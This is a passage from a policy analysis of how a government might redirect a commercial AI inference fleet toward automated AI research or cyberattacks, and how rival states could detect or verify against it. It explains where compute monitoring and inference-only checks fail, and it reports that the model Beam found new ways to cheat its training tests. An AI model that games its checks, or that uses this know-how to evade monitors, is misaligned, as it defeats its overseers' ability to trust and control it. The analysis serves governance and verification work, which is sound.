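An inference fleet would make many more attempts possible. A median run on AISI's network used 73.1 million tokens. At ten trillion tokens a day, OpenAI's fleet could make about 137,000 attempts of that length daily. Many would fail against defended networks, and a campaign that large would be hard to hide, but no government has enough skilled people to attempt anything similar by hand.

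Real attacks have so far shown little sign of such abilities. In September 2026, software companies were issuing security updates at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though it said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Most of these attackers had cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access, so their record is weak evidence of what a government could do with the strongest models and a national fleet.

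To upset the balance of power, a state would have to disable systems that its rival depends on for defense, such as military communications, rather than just break into companies, and do it before the rival could repair them or strike back. No published test comes close to showing that a state could do this. Rivals also catch up quickly. The Decoder puts downloadable models about seven months behind the leading closed ones on one of AISI's older simulated attacks. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, but Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that attackers still benefit more because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely.

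Deployed models can therefore probably break into many ordinary, poorly monitored networks, but it is uncertain whether they could cripple a well-defended military. If they could, the breakout would consist of redirecting those models and removing their safeguards, without needing a research program first.

### Why this is still far from superintelligence

Cyberattacks suit a model with fixed weights unusually well because the goal is clear, each attempt produces feedback from the network, and success can be verified. Superintelligence would also require mastery of tasks such as military strategy, where feedback is slow or ambiguous. A very large group of copies might outperform any human organization on problems whose solutions software can check, but still be no better than one copy at judging which problems matter.

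More thinking time also has limits where success is easy to measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites board-game research in which a program's playing strength eventually levels off as it gets more computation per move. The paper also compares two equally trained models. The first model's token budget grows through both rising spending and better efficiency, while the second's grows through efficiency alone. A breakout program would get one large budget increase when it took over the fleet. After that it would be in the second model's weaker position, because it would get no new chips and could stretch its budget only with better software.

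It would use up that first increase quickly. At 500,000 tokens per problem, ten trillion tokens a day are enough for 20 million problems. Increasing the reasoning per problem a hundredfold reduces that to 200,000 problems, a second hundredfold increase reduces it to 2,000, and a third to 20.

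## Synthetic data and small model updates

In the small-update case, a program can get more out of its tokens by using some of them as synthetic data to train its models. Most of the chip time in this kind of training usually goes to inference, so a government that has taken over an inference fleet already has most of the hardware it needs.

### From attempts to a better model

In the simplest method, a model attempts each problem in a large set many times, and a checker discards the failures. For code, the checker can be a set of tests, and for mathematics it can be software that compares the model's answer with the known one. Training the model on the attempts that passed then makes it more likely to produce similar ones.

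This works because models can occasionally do things they can't yet do reliably. Training on the successes makes them more frequent, and some problems that were slightly too hard become solvable in the next round. But if the model never solves a problem, it has no successes on that problem to train on.

The training itself can take very little computation. In an early case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, software checked the solutions, and the models trained on the correct ones. This took about 0.04 percent of the computation used for the original training.

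Reinforcement learning turns these steps into a loop and also learns from the failures. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe how it works. The current version of the model produces a batch of rollouts, a checker or another model scores them, and the training software updates the weights. The updated model then produces the next batch. In one widely used version, the size and direction of the update depend on how each attempt compares with the others at the same problem:

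advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and succeeds four times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the update makes the successful reasoning more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

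The problems therefore have to match the model's current ability. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report from the startup Prime Intellect, a small model barely improved when it trained on a full set of mathematics problems. It improved significantly once the researchers removed the problems it solved more than half the time or less than an eighth of the time.

Good checkers take more work to build than good problems. Reflection AI, an American developer of downloadable models, collected several million tasks for its model Beam and kept fewer than a million, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). To make some of the programming tasks, an AI agent removed a feature from working software and described what was missing. Beam then had to rebuild the feature and pass tests it could not see. For tasks that involved operating a computer with typed commands, another agent tried to earn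 full marks with wrong or incomplete solutions, and Reflection AI discarded every task where that agent succeeded.

Even so, Beam found new ways to cheat during training. A second model examined the solutions that had passed their tests, and Reflection AI had to keep updating that model's instructions as new tricks appeared. A breakout program would need the same precautions, because when a checker accepts a wrong answer in training, the update makes the model more likely to give that kind of answer again, whereas the same mistake in ordinary use produces only one bad result.

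### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's complete answers. If the program has the teacher's weights, the student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher wrote.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed one case in which a small model was trained on a larger model's detailed explanations. It improved about as much as it would have with ten times the training computation, at about 2.5 percent of the original training cost. A breakout program could use this technique, called distillation, to make AI researchers that need less computation, and so run more of them on the same chips.

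Distillation can also combine several specialist models. Reflection AI trained one version of Beam on reasoning and long tasks and another on conversation and safety, then trained a single student on both. The student kept most of its teachers' abilities. It scored 67.1 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where the reasoning specialist scored 62.2 percent. On the harder DeepSWE benchmark, the student scored 40.2 percent, below the specialist's 43.4 percent.

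Neither use makes the best available model much better. The program can do that by giving the teacher more time to think than the student will have. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a certain score on a science test, while models trained with ten times as much computation needed about 111,000. If the program trains a student to give the teacher's answers after much less thought, the student can become the next teacher, and the process can repeat.

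This is iterated distillation and amplification, which GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* treats as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way by playing the board game Go against itself. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas in research it is often unclear whether thinking longer produced a better answer. Ruiloba Portilla finds no direct evidence that AI companies have closed such a loop, though small models and cheap inference have made it easier to try.

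### How the computing power divides

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the computation for reinforcement learning into three parts:

total = rollouts + updates + scoring

Rollouts usually take the most chip time, although they need less arithmetic per token than updates do. By the usual approximation, generating a token takes two operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses for that token), and training on one takes six. Training on every generated token would therefore take three times as much arithmetic as generating them. But generating tokens one at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, whereas an update can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together.

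The share of each training step taken up by rollouts depends heavily on their length. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 70, 85 and more than 90 percent, but found lower shares in their own tests, which used shorter answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports how the share rises with the permitted length of the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, compares the computing power used for inference and training, as *INTELLECT-2* does.

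| Source | Type of training | Share for rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Ordinary answers | 49% of time |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Longer reasoning | 58% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or longer | Over 95% of time |
| *Olmo 3* | Reasoning, 32 billion parameters | About 83% of computing |
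| *INTELLECT-2* | Mathematics and code, 32 billion parameters | About 82% of computing |

In an extreme case from *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a training step lasted about 413 seconds. The models spent about 385 of those seconds writing and judging answers, and the update took about 10. By contrast, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that updates took longer than rollouts when a small model practiced using software tools over several turns. A breakout program would mostly train large models on long problems, so the higher shares in the table are the better guide.

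Beam is the clearest example of a project whose inference far exceeded its training. Its reinforcement learning ran for about four weeks on up to 10,496 Nvidia GB300 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. Up to 8,576 ran inference and 1,920 updated the weights, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. Pretraining took about 22 days on 6,144 GB300s.

| Stage | Chips | Days | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
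| Pretraining | 6,144 | 22 | 135,000 |
| Rollouts | up to 8,576 | 28 | up to 240,000 |
| Updates | up to 1,920 | 28 | up to 54,000 |

At full capacity, the rollouts took 1.8 times as many chip-days as the pretraining, and the updates took 0.4 times as many. The main training jobs processed more than 80 million rollouts in total.

A commercial inference fleet has much more computing power than Beam's reinforcement learning used. If a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, Beam's reinforcement learning used the equivalent of 26,000 H100s. OpenAI's inference fleet, at Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 480,000 H100s, could run about 18 such projects at once, or fewer if the models were larger than Beam.

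Using the whole fleet to train one model wouldn't make training 18 times faster, because each batch of rollouts has to come from a recent version of the model. The program could instead train many specialists at the same time and then merge them by distillation. Reflection AI has shown this with two specialists, but nobody has published a merger of close to 18.

The rollouts can run on scattered computers instead of in one large, tightly connected data center. *INTELLECT-2* used volunteers' computers around the world for inference and a central cluster for updates. Each new version of the weights took an average of 14 minutes to reach the volunteers. Beam's weights took 12 seconds to reach its inference chips. Ordinary commercial data centers could therefore produce rollouts without much new equipment, while a smaller group of chips did the training.

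### What post-training can add

Older results show that the gains can be uneven. In one case reviewed by Davidson and colleagues, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human examples and preferences, improved at following instructions as much as it would have with 3,900 times the training computation. It didn't improve on many other language tests.

Post-training has since produced broader gains. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much on certain mathematics and science tests as they would have with ten times the training computation. Beam's more recent results cover longer tasks. Beam solved 35 percent of DeepSWE problems when its reinforcement learning was 79 percent complete, and 41 percent at the end. Reflection AI found no sign that the gains were leveling off.

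Some of what Beam learned also carried over to new kinds of task. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any search tasks. Its software engineering scores held steady during a long training phase that used only science, mathematics and competitive programming.

Beam also provides evidence on Ord's argument that reinforcement learning mostly makes longer reasoning useful. After this training, Beam scored higher on DeepSWE than its earlier version at similar answer lengths, and it needed fewer tokens to match the earlier version's score. Such a gain is more valuable to a breakout program than one that depends on longer answers, because it doesn't shrink the workforce.

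But Beam was a new model with only brief post-training before its reinforcement learning began, so some of its gains were probably easy ones. A breakout program would start with models that companies have already trained heavily with reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-2* started from such a model, and its training was less stable than that of a model with the same base but no earlier reinforcement learning. Its report suggests that models may become harder to train stably after several rounds. Large labs have probably improved their methods since 2025, and Beam's training stayed stable for four weeks, but a program that planned to update one model repeatedly would have to solve this problem first.

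### Where feedback is slow

Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is quick and reliable. Google DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training because it could play and score games very quickly, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Mathematics and programming are the closest equivalents for language models. Chan and colleagues warn that progress in fields such as biology may need slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

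AI research falls between these extremes, because software can often score the result but the experiment may take days. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, while each attempt in the TasteVal tests of choosing experiments could use a chip for 40 hours.

Suppose a program trained a model on research tasks of that length, in batches of 4,096 attempts, the size used in *INTELLECT-2*. Each batch would need about 164,000 chip-hours, which a fleet of 480,000 H100s could supply in about 20 minutes. But each attempt would take 40 hours, so 100 batches run one after another would take five and a half months. If the program also trained on attempts by versions of the model up to four updates old, which did no harm in *INTELLECT-2*'s tests on a small model, it could overlap the batches and finish in about six weeks. Even then, the model would have trained on only about 410,000 attempts, compared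 with Beam's 80 million.

The program could train on shorter tasks and hope the skills transfer to longer ones. Beam's improvement at web search is encouraging, but programming and web search are both short digital tasks with clear answers. In a 2026 analysis of data bottlenecks, Forethought judges that skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer only to a limited extent, and that automating AI research may require special training data for most parts of the work.

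Forethought also expects better data to become harder to make once models surpass human experts. Developers can currently record experts at work or turn existing software into practice tasks. Beyond that level, models have to create better examples than people have produced, by thinking longer or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. This matters less for a breakout that aims at a single field, such as hacking.

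### The retraining objection

A critic of this route can argue that copies of a fixed model do not learn deep skills from their own research, because the notes they leave for one another are a poor substitute for training. A language model can become a strong chess player by training on enough games, but not by reading advice about chess. Similarly, if the copies discover an important new method, they will use it like someone who has only read about it, however many ideas they produce per hour. They will not master it until their weights are next updated, and learning a new skill this way may take longer than it takes a person.

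Forethought makes a related argument about what it calls the "paradigm tax". Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, answers and programs about it. There is no comparable body of writing about a method that AI has just invented. Automated researchers could therefore match people at today's methods and then fall behind as their own discoveries made those methods obsolete.

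An automated research program can use its model copies to write the missing training material for a new method, including explanations, example code and practice problems. The next update can then train on this material. Forethought thinks this would work, but it would take extra resources, and models often learn less well from purely synthetic data than from a mixture that includes human writing. Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks more than doubled the length of a software-driven intelligence explosion, though this is a judgment not based on measurements.

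The objection is decisive against the unchanged-weights case, because there is no next update. If the program makes small updates, the objection only concerns how fast the models improve. A four-week round of reinforcement learning can be repeated several times a year, and the copies can keep working with the old weights during each round. But a short update can't make use of a discovery about pretraining or the structure of the network, so the program would have to train a new model from scratch.

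Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much delay retraining would cause. It assumes that AI has already automated all AI research. In its central estimate, software must double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles, if no retraining is needed. With retraining, developers must also halve the length of a training run. This takes one more doubling, which they use to train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes six software doublings instead of five, or about 20 percent longer.

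The retraining penalty is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. With Chan and colleagues' values, the pace doubles after about 2.6 software doublings. Retraining adds one more, which raises the total by almost 40 percent, to about 3.6.

Forethought also built a simple simulation in which software improves about ten times as fast as today, while training a new model initially takes 100 days. In a typical run, software quality becomes infinite (a sign that the simulation's assumptions no longer hold) after about five months without retraining and about 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. Retraining causes a longer delay here than in the first estimate because the simulation starts with long training runs and very fast research, whereas the first estimate assumes that developers shorten training runs gradually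 as research speeds up. A sudden breakout with current models would resemble the simulation more than the first estimate.

The five-month figure is not a valid forecast for a program that makes only small updates, because the simulation without retraining assumes that every algorithmic improvement takes effect at once and is as large as those that usually require a new model. A breakout program would get only the improvements that work on existing models, such as faster inference, better tools and post-training. Forethought leaves the size of these gains out of its calculations, though it says that large enough gains could allow very fast progress without retraining from scratch.

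### When a small update becomes a training run

The line between small and large updates is hard to draw. The absence of new pretraining is not a good enough test, because a project like Beam's reinforcement learning would count as a small update even if it used twice as many chip-days as the pretraining had.

MIRI's draft treaty sets limits on computation instead. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it would prohibit post-training above 10²³ operations and new training runs above 10²⁴. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, so at six operations per parameter it could train on about 700 billion tokens before its updates reached the post-training limit, or about 8,900 tokens for each of its 80 million rollouts. The median rollout took 12 minutes, so the rollouts were probably longer than that, and Beam's updates probably exceeded the limit even if the computation used to generate the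 rollouts isn't counted.

A project like *INTELLECT-2* would be far below the limit. If it ran for two weeks, with an update every 22 minutes from 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, its updates would take about 7 × 10²¹ operations. But a program that repeated this every two weeks would reach 10²³ operations in about six and a half months. The limit has to apply to all the updates that a model and its descendants have received since the breakout began. Otherwise a program could divide a large training run into pieces that each fall below the limit.

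A fixed number of operations is also a larger share of pretraining for some models than for others. 10²³ operations is about 3 percent of the computation used to pretrain Beam, but it would be a far smaller share for a much larger model. In the cases that Davidson and colleagues reviewed in 2023, post-training typically took less than 1 percent of the original training computation. One percent is a reasonable upper bound for a small update, and by that standard the reinforcement learning that produced Beam's gains was a training run of its own.

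A program could also reach the limits of small updates before it used up its allowance. Small updates can improve a model's skills, but they can't give it a new architecture or redo its pretraining with a better method. If the copies' most valuable discoveries required either of these, the government would have to leave those discoveries unused or start the large training run that its rivals were watching for.

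## What a rival state could detect

Intelligence services looking for a large AI project watch for new data centers and big chip orders. A breakout that takes over an existing inference fleet needs neither, so a rival would have to rely on weaker signs, most of which have innocent explanations.

### Signs of a training run and of a redirected fleet

A company that wants to train a much larger model usually has to build a site for it, which takes a year or more. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and analysts can estimate from the size of the cooling equipment how much power the chips will draw. Chip makers, utilities and planning offices also keep records. A rival may therefore know about the project long before training starts.

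A redirected fleet uses buildings that rivals have already photographed and chips they have already counted. Its power use might change only in how it varies over the day. Customers mostly use AI during the day and evening, so the load of an inference fleet rises and falls, while a research program would keep the chips busy around the clock. Training produces a third pattern, because thousands of chips alternate in unison between computing and exchanging results. *From Chips to Grids*, a report from the European think tank interface, treats training and inference as separate energy profiles. Occasional satellite pictures are too coarse to show these patterns, so a rival would need the utility's data or a sensor near the site. Even then, it could mistake a company that fills its quiet hours with cheap overnight work for one running a research program.

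If the government suddenly took half the fleet at a busy time of day, customers would notice within hours. They would get rejected requests, slower answers and lower usage limits, all of which a foreign agency could measure with ordinary paid accounts. The hourly price of renting AI chips would rise as customers looked for capacity elsewhere, and investors would react to the lost revenue. But a chip shortage, a popular new model or a technical fault can cause the same effects, and market data can't show what the freed chips are being used for. A program that used only spare capacity might cause none of these effects.

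A rival could learn little from internet traffic. At about four bytes per token, the ten trillion tokens that OpenAI's fleet can generate in a day come to 40 terabytes, an average of less than 4 gigabits a second, which a single fiber-optic link can carry. An agency that tapped the right cables might see fewer connections to customers, but encryption would hide the content. Traffic between the racks (cabinets of chips) inside a data center is more useful, because training moves far more data between chips than inference does, but a rival needs an insider or a device on the site to measure it.

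The people involved would be harder to hide than the computation. The program needs engineers to run it, managers who know why customers lost service, and officials who gave the order. Researchers might cancel conference talks or move behind new security checks. A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A halt would be a weaker clue at the leading American labs, which already keep their best methods secret, than at Chinese labs that still publish detailed reports.

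Only espionage could show what the copies are working on. A spy or hacker inside a lab might read the list of tasks. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. He gives no evidence for this, but if he is right, China would probably learn of an American program early. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing that don't rely on the other side's cooperation.

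*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways to check compliance: national intelligence, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and three kinds of technical monitoring. It treats satellite images and public information only as supplements. A state can spy without anyone's permission, but other countries can't easily check what its spies report. This matters for deterrence because a state that sabotages a rival's data centers based on secret evidence will struggle to show that it was enforcing a red line.

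A rival state would easily notice a fast takeover but find it hard to interpret. Without a source inside, it could miss a gradual one.

| Sign | Large training run | Redirected fleet | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and chips | New site, large chip orders | No change | Satellites, trade analysts |
| Power use | High, with sharp swings | Less difference between day and night | Sensors near the site, utilities |
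| Service and prices | Little change | Possible rationing and higher prices | Customers, markets |
| Traffic between racks | Heavy | Light, unless models also train | Insiders, devices on site |
| Staff | A large team busy for months | Sudden reassignments, new security rules | Spies, recruiters |
| Publications | A new model at the end | Fewer papers and releases | Anyone who follows the field |

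### Why "large training run" is a moving target

A rival that watches only for large training runs has to decide what counts as large. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated for Epoch AI that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The original run took OpenAI 90 to 100 days. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

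GPT-4 was one of the largest models in the world when OpenAI trained it in 2022. The same computation would now take all of Fairwater about 31 hours, or a twenty-third of the site a month. An outside observer would probably not notice either. The small updates described in the previous section would require even less computation.

Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ a year from now. A fixed limit on training computation will therefore allow stronger models every year. Lowering the limit to keep the strongest permitted model the same will eventually restrict ordinary companies and universities, and inspectors will have many more sites to watch.

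### What existing laws count

The European Union, California and New York use training computation to decide which models need special oversight, but their laws differ in which computation counts toward the total.

| Law | Threshold in operations | Post-training | Synthetic data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Counts | Not mentioned |
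| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Counts | Not mentioned |

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations. According to a recital in the law's non-binding preamble, that total includes computation used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

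California's definition includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Rollouts probably count, since reinforcement learning can't happen without them. It is less clear whether a developer has to count data that one model generates and another learns from. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the law's definitions largely into line with California's.

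Whether a count includes the computation used to generate synthetic data can change the total a great deal. Suppose a program keeps one attempt in ten and trains on it once. For every token it trains on, it uses about 20 operations per active parameter on generation (two for each of ten tokens) and six on training, so a count that left out generation would miss 77 percent of the computation.

If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, as Epoch AI estimates, Fairwater could reach the EU threshold in about 16 hours and the American thresholds in six and a half days. It could reach the 10²³ limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty in less than ten minutes. An inspector who visited once a month could miss a run of any of these sizes.

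None of the three thresholds helps detect a government running many copies of a model with unchanged weights, because running copies doesn't add to the model's training compute. The thresholds would also help little if the government made a small update to the weights, because the leading models have probably passed all three already and further training wouldn't move them into a stricter category.

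California's one rule about use requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the office has no authority over a federal program and no duty to inform a foreign government. The EU's law doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The three laws are useful for regulating companies, and their definitions are a starting point for a treaty, but a rival state would learn little about a breakout from them.

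### Checking that chips only run inference

Two states could agree that certain data centers will run models without training them, and let each other check. Researchers have proposed three main techniques for checking, which work best together.

One option is to limit the bandwidth between racks. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. A trillion-parameter model with one byte per parameter is a terabyte. A data center's internal network can move that between racks in about a second, but at 10 megabytes a second it takes 28 hours. Text for customers needs only a few megabytes a second per rack, so a limit would slow ordinary training enormously and hardly affect a chatbot. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. The engineering firm Amodo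 has built a prototype that enforces such limits on individual trays of chips. Inspectors need to measure only the amount of traffic, so they don't have to read anyone's conversations.

The main weakness of a bandwidth limit is that some training methods need far less communication. How well these methods would work for the largest models is unknown. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. Some legitimate services, such as video generation, also need much more bandwidth than text does, so a single limit won't suit every data center.

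Memory wipes are a second check. A chip used for secret training has to store the changes to the weights, so inspectors can remove those changes by regularly erasing everything in a rack and reloading only approved models. In a first test by Amodo, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unerased. Keeping the storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to less than an hour, but nobody has demonstrated this.

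The third technique is to recompute samples. Devices called network taps record everything that enters and leaves a rack. The operator commits to a complete record in advance, usually by handing over a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. Inspectors then choose some pieces of work at random, and a separate computer repeats them with the declared model and input. If the output doesn't match, the declaration was false. When inspectors recheck a fraction f of the work, their chance of catching at least one of n false records is:

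1 − (1 − f)^n

Inspectors who recompute one record in a thousand have a 63 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1,000 records and a 99.3 percent chance if the operator falsifies 5,000. Hiding a large training run would require falsifying far more. Rechecking therefore takes only a small part of a data center's capacity, although the software has to give exactly repeatable results. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports a slowdown of about 5 percent from this requirement.

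The two sides also have to decide who controls the computer that does the rechecking. If the inspectors control it, they can read the code and see whether it trains a model, but the owner risks leaks. If the owner controls it, inspectors can check only outward features, such as how much data and computation each answer used. This may be enough to rule out training, because training on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much input as a million-token conversation.

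None of this is ready for use between hostile states. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical methods until they have been researched and tested much more. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by Scott Alexander, estimates that preparing the technology would take one to two years. Cost is less of an obstacle. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware cost at a few billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent added to the cost of each new data center.

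### How AI research passes the test

If all of these checks worked perfectly on a fleet with a million copies doing AI research, inspectors would find approved models reading and writing text, with no change to any weights. The recomputed samples would match the originals. The operator would have truthfully described the work as inference, because automated research is inference.

The people who design these systems acknowledge this limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording an AI data center's traffic as evidence of what its chips computed, and leaves others to decide which workloads to allow. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that checking the ratio of training to inference won't be enough to stop covert AI development, because the ratio contains too little information.

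An inference-only rule would still hinder a breakout program. On the monitored chips, the copies couldn't run experiments that train models, and the program couldn't make even small updates to the copies' weights. A rival enforcing the rule would also have to track where the output went, since the fleet could generate synthetic data for training elsewhere. Even under the rule, current models might already be good enough, with their weights unchanged, for a burst of useful research or a campaign of cyberattacks.

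To remove that danger, an agreement has to cover what the inference is used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) already lists a system's uses at inference time among the claims that states might want to verify. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that could verify these uses with network taps and random samples. The same records that distinguish training from inference could show whether a data center runs only approved models and surrounding software, and whether it avoids a list of forbidden uses. Inspectors would examine the samples in rooms with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs might later be an alternative. These cryptographic proofs can verify a statement about a computation without revealing its contents, but they still take far more computation than the work they check.

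### The terms of Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is both a scenario and a proposal. In it, the United States and China agree to ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. AI continues to improve under a ceiling that both countries raise together, with a long pause in the mid-2030s when AI is at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years.

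Both countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate existing ones. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. The chips would go to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. If the agreement collapsed, each country could disable the computing power the other had added since signing, through switches in the chips or by seizing data centers built in third countries. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges the criticism that the new computing power would be "dry tinder" for a later race.

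Under the plan, data centers that train AI would publish logs of their work, including model designs and training methods, so that rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists could look for danger. Data centers that serve customers would keep customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo prefers public logs to monthly audits because the audits might leave a lab weeks to do as it liked, and the auditors might mistake dangerous research for harmless safety work.

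This separation makes research on a customer fleet a violation even if no weights change. To guard against such research, Plan A calls for publicly available models to be bad at AI research, so that a redirected fleet would be less useful, and for governments to monitor most inference. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team argues that this monitoring would make it very hard for a secret project to use legally deployed expert-level models for AI research. The team puts the chance that a covert project reaches that level undetected before 2040 at about 10 percent, and the chance that the whole agreement falls apart or seriously degrades by then at about 50 percent.

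Making deployed models bad at AI research is probably the stronger safeguard in the long run, because it doesn't depend on reading anyone's conversations. But it comes too late for current models, which companies have trained to be good at AI research. It would also have to withstand small updates to the model, which could restore the skill.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and all the other countries could verify what they were doing. This outside verification is essential because in a breakout the government itself breaks the agreement, so monitoring by its own officials is worthless to the rival. The rival needs proof that the monitoring covered every rack and that nobody suppressed the results.

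Kokotajlo also suggests a simpler domestic rule as an early step, requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power for customers and 20 percent for research and development. A national regulator could check this from contracts and bills. A foreign government would find it much harder, since it would have to know who the customers were and what they wanted, and the state it is monitoring can be a customer too.

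### Privacy, trade secrets and ordinary code

The strongest objection to monitoring inference is that it could expose almost everything people do with AI. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critic of the plan points out that the taps would make inference available to governments as readable text. Providers could promise to store nothing (zero data retention), but the plan limits how much computing power could carry that guarantee. Worldwide, it would allow the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for consumer inference with the guarantee, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with none. Anyone with access to the taps could monitor businesses, political campaigns and ordinary people if they all come to rely on AI.

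*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the American government can already see what happens in data centers if it wants to, and that publication would give the public and foreign governments the same view of AI development. Alexander mentions that OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. But the critics are right that taps would be a large step beyond present practice, because investigators now need a reason to demand particular records, while taps would give officials permanent access to all of them.

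In reply to the critic, Kokotajlo said Plan A would still work if a much larger share of inference had zero data retention. That change would make the plan less effective against a redirected fleet, because such a program needs capacity that nobody can inspect. Even 100,000 uninspected H100s could support about 600,000 workers, at the earlier rate of six per chip. Plan A addresses this by allowing only relatively weak models on those chips.

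Software could also do the reading. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a system in which an AI company and its business customer sign a plan that sets out what a monitor may look for. An AI classifier then runs inside a sealed part of a chip that can prove which program it is running. The classifier evaluates only what is within the agreed scope, and both sides must sign again to change that scope. Two states could adapt this by agreeing on "large-scale AI research" as the scope and reporting only a total abroad. But they would have to trust the sealed hardware to withstand each other's intelligence services, and Baker and colleagues find that security features built into chips face severe problems when the supplier is untrusted.

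Trade secrets are harder to protect than models. If inspectors' equipment could leak no more than 1,000 bits a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model through it would take about 250 years. Stealing a 20-page description of a new training method, at about 50 kilobytes, would take less than seven minutes. Plan A avoids this problem at its research sites by making companies publish their methods. The plan acknowledges that this would cut the labs' profits significantly, and critics object that it would weaken property rights and the incentive to innovate. A state that considers its algorithms a military advantage has even more reason to refuse to publish them.

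AI research is also hard to detect because it looks like ordinary programming. An engineer speeding up a bank's fraud detection may write the same kind of code as an AI speeding up a language model. Students train small networks for coursework, and thousands of companies test AI agents. A classifier that processes one session often can't determine what the result is for, especially if the project is split into many small tasks. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages, reviewers would have 4 million to read every day.

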